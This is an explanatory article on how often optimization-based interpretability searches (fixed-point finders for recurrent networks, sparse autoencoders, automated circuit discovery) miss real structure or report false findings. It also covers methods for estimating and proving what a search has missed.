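# How reliable are optimization-based searches for hidden structure in neural networks?

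## What these searches look for and how they can go wrong

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them, but leaves no record of what the intermediate numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from those numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several units of explanation that researchers in the field use: single neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of populations of neurons, and the path that a network's state follows over time.

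Researchers cannot read features, circuits or the landmarks of such a path directly off the constants, so they find them with an optimizer, a program that starts from a candidate answer and changes it step by step to improve a numerical score, the objective. Developers have begun to use the results in safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had included experiments with features found in this way and with attribution graphs, which map how internal components influence one another. Anyone who relies on such a search needs to know how often it misses real structure and how often it produces false findings.

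### The three searches

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat a list of 512 activations as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and they speak of directions in that space as they would on a map.

In a recurrent network the activations at one moment feed into the activations at the next, so the state of the network traces a path through this space. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. An attracting fixed point can hold a memory, while a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, can steer the network from one memory to another. Running the network until it settles will find attractors but not saddles. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, therefore turned the problem into a minimization. They write the motion of the network as $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $x$ is the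 state and $F$ gives its velocity, and minimize

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2,$$

half the squared speed. Because $q$ is a sum of squares, it equals zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The search starts from many states that the network visits in normal operation, and the output is a list of the points where the runs ended: 26 distinct fixed points from 600 starts, in a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. A run can also end at a slow point, where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak keep those as well, since a state that barely moves can do the work of a memory over the length of a task.

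Feature dictionaries address a different obstacle. In language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that the network represents more properties than it has neurons, by giving each property its own direction in activation space. A feature is such a direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an activation vector $x$ as a list of coefficients $c$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Training minimizes

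$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The output is the dictionary. Each of its entries, with its coefficient, is a latent. The hope is that every feature the network really uses has a nearly parallel entry in the dictionary.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, researchers claim, produces a given behaviour, such as completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represent the network as a graph of components joined by edges, which their algorithm, ACDC, searches for a circuit. ACDC uses activation patching, which replaces the value passing along an edge with the value from an input that does not call for the behaviour, and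 measures how much the output changes. It works backwards from the output and permanently deletes an edge if the deletion adds less than a threshold $\tau$ to the divergence between the circuit's predictions and those of the full network. The remaining edges form the circuit. For the date task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

### Why the starting point matters

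A ten-kilometre strip of hilly ground might have a deep valley with its floor at kilometre 2 and a shallower one with its floor at kilometre 7, separated by a ridge at kilometre 4. A ball released on the deep valley's side of the ridge rolls into that valley, but one released on the other side stops in the shallower valley. The floor of the shallower valley is a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but not the lowest overall. The ground on each side of the ridge is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends at the same place.

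An objective with many separate valleys like these is nonconvex. A convex objective curves upward or runs straight everywhere, so any minimum that a local search reaches is also the lowest. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, describe convex problems as ones that software solves reliably without needing a good initial guess. For nonconvex problems, they list two compromises. Local methods can handle very large problems but "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is". Global methods find the best solution, but in the worst case their computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

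The usual remedy is to run a local method many times from different starts. In the strip of hills, a random release reaches the deep valley with probability 0.4, so it takes two and a half releases on average. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) explains that the expected number of starts is generally about one divided by the basin's share of the space. That share can shrink very fast as the number of dimensions grows. A basin that spans half the range in every direction fills a quarter of a square, less than a thousandth of a ten-dimensional cube, and about one part in $10^{30}$ of a hundred-dimensional one. Sussillo and Barak avoid some of this trouble by starting from states the network actually visits, but their search may then never find fixed points far from those states. Basins also depend on the optimizer, since a heavier ball with some momentum would cross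 ridges that stop a light one. *DEFT-FUNNEL* (2019), which presents a solver for global optimization, therefore defines basins relative to a given local search procedure.

All three searches face this problem. If a recurrent network has several fixed points, $q$ has a minimum at each one. For dictionaries, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed a close approximation of the reconstruction error in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. With the set of active latents fixed, this approximation is convex in the encoding weights alone and in the dictionary alone, but the optimizer can still get stuck when it adjusts both. Circuit selection has no slope to follow because each edge is either in or out. With 32,000 edges there are $2^{32{,}000}$ possible subsets, too many to test, so ACDC removes one edge at a time and never restores it. The order in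 which it tries the edges can change the result, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their cases.

### Misses and false discoveries

A search can fail to report structure that is in the network (a miss) or report structure that is not (a false discovery). Suppose a network contains 100 real items of some kind, and a search reports 80, of which 60 are real. It has made 40 misses and 20 false discoveries. Its recall, the share of real items that it found, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its precision, the share of reported items that are real, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Either figure alone is easy to raise, since a search that reports everything has perfect recall, and one that reports only its single safest item will probably have perfect precision.

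Conmy and colleagues ask the same two questions about circuits, namely whether a method identifies the right subgraph and whether it leaves out components that play no part. They measure the first with recall and the second with the false positive rate, the share of irrelevant edges that the method wrongly includes. A low false positive rate can mislead when real edges are rare. If a circuit has 68 real edges among 32,000, a method that finds all of them with a false positive rate of 1% also returns about 319 wrong ones, so its precision is below 18%.

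Counting also requires a rule for what qualifies as a match. For edges, the rule is identity. For fixed points, it is a numerical tolerance, and a loose tolerance leads to slow points being wrongly counted as fixed points. For features, it is usually a minimum similarity between two directions, so recall depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

False positives are easier to detect than misses. A researcher can test a reported fixed point by plugging it into $F$ and checking that the result is zero. A miss gives the researcher nothing to test, and recall can't be calculated for an ordinary trained network because nobody knows how many real items there are to find.

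### Three causes of error

Search failure occurs when the optimizer stops at a solution worse than the best one its objective allows, like the ball in the shallow valley. When the goal is to find every minimum, as with fixed points, a set of runs also fails if it misses a minimum because no run started in that minimum's basin.

An objective failure occurs when the best solution under the objective is not the true structure. Suppose a network represents two properties along perpendicular directions, but in the researcher's sample of text they always occur together and equally strongly. A dictionary with one unit-length entry for each property has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ every time they appear. A dictionary with a single diagonal entry reconstructs the same activations exactly, with a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. A perfect optimizer would therefore choose the diagonal entry, and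 the search would find one feature where the network has two.

Non-uniqueness means that several different structures satisfy the criterion equally well. If two components supply the same answer and either one is enough, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second reproduce the behaviour perfectly but share no components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use the statistical term identifiability for the opposite case, in which exactly one explanation meets fixed standards of validity. They trained networks small enough to enumerate every candidate and found many circuits that replicated a network without error. Precision and recall are hard to interpret in such cases because they measure agreement with one chosen answer when others are equally valid.

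Machine translation provides a measured case of search failure and objective failure in the same system. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence, and the standard method, beam search, looks for the most probable one by keeping only a few promising beginnings at each word. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) compared beam search with a slow but exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. These search failures had hidden an objective failure, because the most probable output was often a bad translation. It was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and switching to exact search lowered the usual quality score from 30.3 to 2.1.

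When the correct answer is known, scoring it on the same objective helps to tell the causes of failure apart. If it scores better than the optimizer's answer, the search failed. If it scores worse, the objective ranks a wrong answer above the correct one. A tie between different answers suggests that the solution is not unique. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) uses a test of this type and finds search errors in at most 1% of cases and many more model errors. Its count of search errors is a lower bound, because another output might score higher than both the correct transcript and the one the search returned.

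Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. More restarts can fix only search failure, and the translation result suggests they can make matters worse when the objective is wrong. Objective failure requires a better objective. Neither remedy helps with non-uniqueness, where more computing only produces more equally good answers. Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to non-uniqueness. A researcher can require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or allow someone to control it, or can add stricter criteria until fewer candidates remain. The choice between candidates can matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies what happens when such explanations serve as filed evidence, found that the circuits it examined were not functionally interchangeable.

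Of the three searches, the fixed-point search has the objective that best matches its target, because $q$ is zero exactly at the fixed points. If it misses a fixed point, the fault is therefore almost by definition in the search. The searches for dictionaries and circuits have no objective that matches their targets as well.

### Why a good score is not enough

The optimizer's score measures how well a candidate meets the objective, but a good score doesn't show that a dictionary or circuit is real. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so recovery of the true structure has to be tested separately. In an experiment with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), three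 of four sparse autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. For fixed points, the score does show whether a reported point is real, up to numerical tolerance, but not whether the search missed others.

Four other kinds of evidence have to fill the gap. The most direct is a test with known answers, or ground truth, in which researchers build data or a network that contains a given structure, run the search, and count the misses and false discoveries. The results may not carry over to a real network, whose structure may be harder to find or of a different type.

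Researchers can check a search without ground truth by repeating it with a different random seed or sample of inputs and comparing the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a circuit depends on the whole procedure that produced it, including the choice of inputs and settings, and that researchers should report how much it varies between runs, as they would report the error bar on any other estimate. Disagreement between runs can come from search failure, non-uniqueness, or sensitivity to the sample. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run may fall into the same wide basin around a wrong answer.

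A null baseline applies the same search to a case constructed so that the structure is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. If a search scores nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, the score is poor evidence that training created the structure.

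Finally, a proof, or certificate, can establish a specific property of a result under stated conditions. For example, it can show that a given region of a network's state space contains no fixed points beyond those already listed. This rules out a missed fixed point in that region, whereas more restarts would only make one less likely.

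## Searching for the fixed points of a recurrent network

Sussillo and Barak stated their method for networks that move continuously, but most researchers apply it to networks that update in steps. Here $F(h)$ stands for the state that follows $h$, so the velocity is $F(h) - h$ and the function to minimize is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - F(h)\|^2.$$

The researcher picks starting states, minimizes $q$ from each one, decides which end points count as fixed, removes duplicates and outliers, and studies the network's motion around the points that remain. Each of these steps can cause a miss or a false discovery.

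The choice of input can also affect which fixed points a search finds, because $F$ depends on the input and the researcher has to hold it constant. One of the networks that Sussillo and Barak analysed generates sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a different constant input. They found a fixed point at the centre of the oscillation for every input, and those points don't exist without the input. For networks driven by brief pulses, such as their three-bit memory, they set the input to zero because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses.

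### Choosing the starting states

To collect the 600 starting points for the three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak drove the network through every possible transition between its memories and sampled the recorded states at random. Eight of the 26 fixed points they found were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they weakened an input pulse, the state passed closer and closer to one of these saddles, which suggests that the network uses the saddle to switch memories.

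*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) turned the method into a general software tool. It computes derivatives automatically, whereas earlier programs needed them worked out by hand for each network design. In a 16-unit network of a different design, trained on the same memory task, it again found eight attractors with saddles between them.

The number of starting points varies widely in practice. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 states that their network had visited while classifying test reviews as positive or negative. An earlier paper on the same task, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), explains that it sampled visited states in order to focus on the network's actual operation.

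By contrast, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, used six starts for each of two rhythms in a 100-unit network. One start was the network's mean activity during the rhythm, and the other five were copies of it with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each unit, which put them only about 0.1 from the original. For each rhythm, all six runs ended at the same point, but starts so close together probably share a basin, so their agreement is no evidence about the rest of the state space. The paper claims only that the point is isolated in its neighbourhood, which is enough for its purpose of explaining oscillations around that mean. Six such starts couldn't support a claim to have listed the network's fixed points.

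### Minimizing the speed

Minimizing $q$ can lead to saddles as well as attractors. In a two-dimensional example from Sussillo and Barak, with a saddle between two attractors, some runs ended at the saddle and others at an attractor, depending on where they started.

A run stops where the slope of $q$ is zero. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each unit alters the next state of every unit. The slope is then

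$$\nabla q = (I - J)^{\top}(h - F(h)),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is zero at a fixed point, where $h - F(h) = 0$. It is also zero if the network is still moving but the matrix in front happens to send that particular velocity to zero. In a large network this takes only one unlucky direction, and Sussillo and Barak consider it the most common cause of local minima of $q$ that are not fixed points.

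Default software settings can also limit how far a search travels. The fixed-point finder in the rnntoolkit package uses an optimizer called Adam, with a default initial step size of 0.0001 and a maximum of 5,000 steps. Adam rarely changes a coordinate by much more than the step size in one step, so a coordinate can move only about 0.5 from its start, which is a quarter of the range for a unit whose activity runs from −1 to 1. If the nearest fixed point is farther away, the search ends before reaching it.

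### Cleaning the list

Because of rounding, the computed $q$ is almost never exactly zero, so the researcher needs a tolerance. Yamaguti and Nakamura accepted points with $q$ below $10^{-10}$, and the points they report had values below $10^{-18}$. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) accepted anything below $10^{-8}$. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* instead ran the network forward from 20 states until its squared movement per step fell below $10^{-5}$. This procedure can find attractors but not saddles.

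These numbers aren't directly comparable. Some papers leave out the factor of ½, and the 2019 sentiment paper divides by the number of units. The time step matters too. In the rhythm network, each unit moves only part of the way towards its target at every step. When training begins, that fraction is 2%, which makes $q$ 2,500 times smaller than in a network with the same fixed points whose units move the whole way. A tolerance is easier to judge as a distance. A state with a given $q$ moves by $\sqrt{2q}$ per step, which is 0.014 for $q = 10^{-4}$ and about a millionth for $q = 10^{-12}$.

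Some programs leave the user to decide which end points to keep. rnntoolkit ends the minimization when every run either has $q$ below $10^{-12}$ or has practically stopped improving. A run stuck in a local minimum meets the second condition, so its end point is returned along with the others. The function records each final $q$ but doesn't filter on it. The equivalent tool in BrainPy has a step that excludes points with $q$ above a threshold.

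Many runs end at the same place, so the researcher also needs a rule for merging duplicates. A loose rule can merge two real fixed points into one, and a strict rule can count one point several times. When a network has a continuous line of slow points, as the sentiment networks do, the number of "distinct" points depends mostly on the merging distance and the number of runs.

Rules for removing outliers can also make a search miss real fixed points. By default, rnntoolkit discards points far from the starting states, on the reasonable assumption that they have little to do with the task. A function in renn, a package for analysing recurrent networks, can instead remove any point that has no other point within a chosen distance, even if it is a real fixed point.

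### Linearizing around the points

Close to a fixed point $h^*$, the network behaves almost linearly, and each step approximately multiplies the displacement from $h^*$ by $J$. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which displacements along its eigenvectors grow or shrink at each step. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1. Complex eigenvalues describe rotation, and their angle gives its frequency.

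Yamaguti and Nakamura used this to test their two points. The only growing rotation had a frequency of 27.7 Hz at the first point and 34.4 Hz at the second. When they let the network run freely from its mean activity in each rhythm, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. This match is evidence that the points help set the rhythm, which a low $q$ could not have shown.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) credit finding fixed points and linearizing around them with many insights, but note that the approach isn't guaranteed to work. A list of fixed points doesn't determine which one to linearize around for a given state. The linear approximation also drifts away from the real network over many steps, so they compared the standard method's predictions with the network only one step ahead. The method's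 theoretical support is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A continuous line of fixed points breaks this condition, although Smith and colleagues say this has caused little trouble in practice.

### A fixed point that does not exist

Even a network with a single unit can produce a false discovery. Suppose its update is $F(x) = \tanh(2x + b)$, where $b$ is a constant input. At $b = 0.5$ it has attracting fixed points at about −0.80 and 0.99, and a repelling one between them at about −0.59. As $b$ increases, the two negative fixed points move towards each other until they merge and vanish at $b \approx 0.533$, leaving only the attractor at about 0.99.

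At $b = 0.55$, $x$ and $F(x)$ are no longer equal anywhere near the old pair, but at $x \approx -0.716$ they differ by only 0.0086. $q$ has a local minimum of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ there, and a run that starts nearby ends at it. Sussillo and Barak call such a remnant a ghost. A researcher with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would report a fixed point that does not exist, and one with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would reject the point. The stricter tolerance makes the error rarer but doesn't rule it out. At $b = 0.535$ the fixed points are still gone, but the minimum of $q$ is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, which is below even the stricter tolerance.

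Linearization makes this mistake harder to notice. In one dimension, the slope of $q$ can be zero away from a fixed point only if the derivative of $F$ is exactly 1. In the linearized system, small displacements then neither grow nor shrink, which is the pattern researchers look for when explaining how a network stores a continuous value. The ghost therefore looks as if it could hold a value indefinitely, but the unit does not stay near it. If the unit starts at −1 with $b = 0.55$, it moves slowly through the region around −0.716, crosses zero on the 26th step and has settled near 0.99 by the 30th.

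The simplest check is to keep minimizing $q$. At a real fixed point, $q$ keeps falling until it reaches the limit set by rounding error, but at this ghost it levels off at $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Running the network forward from the reported point is less conclusive, because the state also drifts away from a real saddle.

### When slow points are the target

Many users of the method would reply that they were looking for slow points anyway. If the one-unit network's task lasted only five steps, a state that started at −0.716 would drift by less than 0.05, which might be good enough. Sussillo and Barak add that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one, and that a slow point can funnel many paths into one, as a fixed point can.

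Sussillo and Barak's best evidence comes from a 100-unit network that outputs the average of its last two inputs. An ideal solution would store the two values on a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a surface of slow points, with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$, and the search found only two fixed points. Sussillo and Barak concede that these two, with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, may be ghosts rather than true fixed points, but they argue that this would make no practical difference. To test whether the slow points explained the computation, they replaced the network with a series of linear approximations, each taken around the nearest of 2,000 slow points. These approximations reproduced the two updates that the network makes after each new input, with mean squared errors of 0.074 and 0.0067.

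Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for every sufficiently slow point, whether or not it was a local minimum of $q$. They wanted points where a linear approximation works well, which only requires the movement there to be small compared with the linear term.

This is a good reason to study slow points, but not to call them fixed points. The intent-detection paper uses "fixed point" for both, as does *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, which acknowledges that its minimization may stop at local minima. Readers can't tell whether the network can hold a memory indefinitely or only for a few dozen steps. A tolerance tied to the length of the task would be more informative. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* does something like this by keeping points that are slow enough on the timescale of its task.

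### Why the search misses fixed points

The same one-unit network shows how a search can miss a fixed point however many starts it uses. With $b$ back at 0.5, the network has fixed points at −0.80, −0.59 and 0.99. If the task always begins with $x$ between 0 and 1, the network settles at 0.99 and never visits a negative state. Suppose the researcher starts the search from states the network visits and minimizes $q$ by small downhill steps. Starts below 0.19 then lead to −0.59 and the rest lead to 0.99, so none of them finds the attractor at −0.80.

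This miss hardly affects an explanation of how the network does its task, but it matters a great deal for understanding what happens outside the task, because a disturbance that pushed the state below −0.59 would leave the network stuck at −0.80.

Starting from random states instead of visited ones solves the problem for one unit, since about 15% of the range from −1 to 1 leads to −0.80, but it works badly for many units. Ten unconnected copies of this unit form a network with $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ fixed points. The basin of the fixed point with every unit at −0.80 takes up $0.155^{10}$ of the space, so random starts find it about once in 130 million attempts.

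Unlike this toy case, real networks have connections, which can remove fixed points or create new ones, but they too can have large numbers of fixed points. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) studies networks with random connections and finds that the number of fixed points grows exponentially with network size as the activity becomes chaotic. The growth is slower when pairs of units tend to influence each other in the same way and much faster when they tend to do so in opposite ways. Searches can also miss fixed points in small cases. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) reports that in one network, for which an exact method had found all 17 fixed points, an approximate search given the same amount of computing usually missed some.

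### Following a curve instead

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a search that doesn't go downhill at all. They pick a direction $c$ and consider every state $v$ at which the network's velocity $f(v)$ is parallel to $c$:

$$f(v) = \alpha c,$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number, positive, negative or zero. This set of states is the directional fiber of $c$. It contains every fixed point, because a velocity of zero satisfies the equation with $\alpha = 0$. For a network of $N$ units there are $N$ equations and $N + 1$ unknowns (the $N$ activities and $\alpha$), so the solutions normally form a curve. A program can follow the curve and record a fixed point wherever $\alpha$ passes through zero.

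At each step, the program computes the curve's direction and moves a short distance that way. Because the curve bends, this takes the program slightly off the curve, and Newton's method, a standard technique for solving equations, brings it back. If the step is too long, the correction could land on a different part of the curve and skip the fixed points in between. Katz and Reggia prove how long a step can safely be when the network's weight matrix is invertible. Within that limit, the program reaches the same point it would by following the curve continuously, and it can't accidentally reverse direction.

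For the one-unit network, the curve is the whole line of possible states, because all velocities in one dimension are parallel. At $b = 0.5$, a traversal downward from 0.99 would pass −0.59 and then reach −0.80, the attractor that the other search missed. At $b = 0.55$, it would pass the ghost without recording anything, because $\alpha$ comes close to zero there but never changes sign.

To compare this method with a conventional search, Katz and Reggia needed a rule for deciding which points were fixed. They calculated how far rounding errors could push each unit's computed velocity from its true value, and used that bound instead of choosing a tolerance. If any unit's computed velocity exceeded the bound, they rejected the point, since it could not be fixed. They accepted all other points, although a ghost slower than the rounding error would also pass. They estimated one part of the bound,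 the error of the computer's tanh function, from 65,536 test values. They treated two accepted points as duplicates if every unit differed by less than $2^{-21}$, about half a millionth.

The baseline was an existing solver that can also stop at local minima of the speed. On one 64-unit network, the fiber method found 694 fixed points that the baseline missed, but missed 476 that the baseline found. The network therefore had at least 1,170 fixed points, and neither search came close to finding them all. Katz and Reggia report that the fiber method had a significant advantage of this kind in networks of 24, 32, 48 and 64 units.

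They singled out this network because some of the baseline's points were hard to classify, so the test might have wrongly rejected real fixed points. Even if all the doubtful points were real and distinct, the baseline would gain only 86, less than half of its deficit of 218. In the same check across all networks of those four sizes, the doubtful points made up 27.7% of the difference on average.

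The 476 points also show that following a fiber can miss fixed points, even though every fiber contains all of them. A fiber can consist of several separate curves, and a program that follows one never reaches the others. The two methods miss different points for different reasons, so running both gives a longer list than either alone, and the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many points both missed.

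## Estimating what a search has missed, and proving that nothing is missing

After running a search from many starting states, a researcher wants to know whether more starts would find anything new. For a single fixed point, this is simple arithmetic. If its basin of attraction has a share $p$ of the distribution from which the researcher draws the starting states, the probability that $n$ independent starts all miss it is

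$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$, 1,000 starts miss the fixed point 37% of the time, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. If a network has 100 fixed points with basins of this size, 3,000 starts miss about five of them on average, and about 7,600 are needed for a 95% chance of finding them all.

The share depends on where the starts are drawn from. In the one-unit network, for example, the attractor at −0.80 has a share of zero if all the starts lie between 0 and 1, so adding more starts from that range will never find it.

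The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows $p$ for an undiscovered fixed point. The researcher has to estimate it from the pattern of the solutions already found.

### Estimates from a single search

Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, treat each run as a draw from an urn that contains an unknown number of colours. They assume at the outset that every possible number of solutions is equally likely, and that every way of dividing the starting distribution among the basins is equally likely too. If $n$ starts have then found $w$ distinct solutions, the expected total number of solutions is

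$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

and the expected share of the starting distribution that belongs to undiscovered basins is

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The undiscovered share is also the probability that the next start finds a new solution. If 100 starts have found 10 solutions, the formulas give an estimated total of 11.25 solutions and an undiscovered share of 1.1%. A third formula gives a probability of only 33% that all the solutions have been found.

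One of their stopping rules ends the search when the estimated total, rounded to a whole number, equals the number of solutions found. With 10 solutions, this takes a little over 230 starts. The number of starts needed grows with the square of the number of solutions, so a network with 1,000 fixed points would need about two million.

For Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory, the expected total is 27.2 fixed points and the undiscovered share is 0.2%, assuming that each of their 600 runs ended at one of the 26 fixed points they reported. The runs started from states that the network visits, so these figures cover only fixed points that the search can reach from such states. Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that their results hold for any starting distribution, as long as each basin's share is measured under that distribution.

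The estimated total can be far too low when basins differ greatly in size. Lagaris and Tsoulos, in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, tested two rules based on these formulas on 21 functions with known numbers of minima, running each rule 100 times per function. The first rule stopped the search when the estimated undiscovered share reached 0.1%, and the second when the estimated total came within 0.5 of the number found. With either rule, the search found every minimum of most functions, including one with 400 minima. On a four-dimensional function with 100 minima, however, it stopped after finding an average of 20 under the first rule and 12 under the second.

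This is probably because a few wide basins took up most of the space. Eighty narrow basins can together occupy a fraction of a percent of it, so the estimated share can be nearly right even when the estimated total is badly wrong. Lagaris and Tsoulos also proposed three rules that extend the search after each late discovery. Searches using these rules found between 73 and 95 of the 100 minima, but needed roughly a thousand times as many function evaluations.

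Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas use only $n$ and $w$, and ignore how often the search found each solution. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, uses some of that information and needs no assumption about basin sizes. If $f_1$ is the number of solutions found exactly once, the estimated undiscovered share is

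$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, take a solution with share $p$. The probability that $n$ starts find it exactly once is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is the solution's share multiplied by the probability that $n-1$ starts all miss it. Summing this over all solutions gives the expected undiscovered share after $n-1$ starts.

Suppose again that 100 starts find 10 solutions. If the search found each one ten times, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If it found one of them 91 times and the other nine once each, the estimate is 9%. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives 1.1% in both cases. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the list is complete, because 100 starts have a 90% chance of missing a basin with a share of 0.1%.

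### Estimates from two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, works for two lists of solutions. Suppose that one search finds 60 fixed points, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second search found two-thirds of the points on the first list. If it found two-thirds of all fixed points, its 50 points imply a total of

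$$\frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75.$$

The two lists contain 70 distinct points between them, so the estimate is that both searches missed five.

Hauenstein and Sherman, in *Using monodromy to statistically estimate the number of solutions*, used this method to estimate how many solutions there are to polynomial equations that arise in the design of mechanical linkages. They varied the equations' constants around a closed loop and followed the known solutions as they moved. When the constants returned to their original values, some of the paths ended at different solutions, and these formed the second catch. For one problem known to have 1,442 solutions, the estimates were within 2.9% of the true number when the search had found only 52% of the solutions.

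Three earlier papers on another of their problems had reported 5,735, 5,743 and 5,754 solutions, which shows how hard it is to recognize an incomplete list. Hauenstein and Sherman confirmed the highest figure with a trace test. This test shifts part of the system steadily and checks whether the average position of the solutions moves in a straight line, which it generally doesn't if a solution is missing. The test requires polynomial equations, so it does not apply directly to a network built from tanh units.

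Capture–recapture assumes that a solution found by one search is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of attempts to count disease cases from overlapping records, explains that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimated total too low. Two fixed-point searches are usually dependent in this way because both find wide basins easily and narrow ones rarely. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of capture are enough to create such dependence, even if neither source influences the other.

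The error can be large. Suppose a network has 100 fixed points with wide basins and 100 with narrow ones, and each of two searches finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each search finds 100 points, and about 82 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then 122, but the true number is 200. A fixed point that neither search can reach adds nothing to the estimate.

Using two different methods helps if they miss different things, as Katz and Reggia's fiber search and conventional search seem to. But two lists of results aren't enough to measure how dependent they are on each other, so the review of French databases recommends at least three sources.

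### A check that can prove a miss

For many networks, a theorem from topology can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete. Suppose that the update $F$ maps every point of a box to a point strictly inside the box. A network with the update $h \mapsto \tanh(Wh + b)$ always does this to the box in which every unit lies between −1 and 1. For each fixed point, compute the sign of

$$\det(I - J),$$

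where $J$ is the Jacobian at that point. If none of these determinants is zero, which is what mathematicians mean by calling the fixed points nondegenerate, the signs over all the fixed points in the box add up to exactly 1.

The network $x \mapsto \tanh(2x)$ has fixed points at 0 and ±0.9575. At 0 the derivative $J$ is 2, so $1 - J = -1$ and the sign is negative. At ±0.9575 the derivative is about 0.17, so both signs are positive, and the three signs sum to $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$. A search that found only the two attractors, ±0.9575, would get a sum of 2, which proves that it missed something. A search that found only 0.9575 would get the correct sum of 1, because the two points it missed have opposite signs and cancel.

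The check takes little computation, and it casts doubt on the best-known list of fixed points in the field. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory runs in continuous time, so a fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. The theorem applies because tanh limits the input that the units can send one another. The eight attractors contribute +8, the two points with four unstable directions contribute +2, and the 16 saddles with one unstable direction contribute −16, for a total of −6 instead of the required +1.

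If all 26 points are real and nondegenerate, the network must therefore have at least seven more fixed points, each with an even number of unstable directions. The total would then be at least 33, whereas Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives 27.2. The two results are compatible because the formula covers only points the search can reach from visited states, and the missing points may lie elsewhere. Alternatively, some of the reported saddles may be ghosts or have determinants too close to zero for the sign to be reliable.

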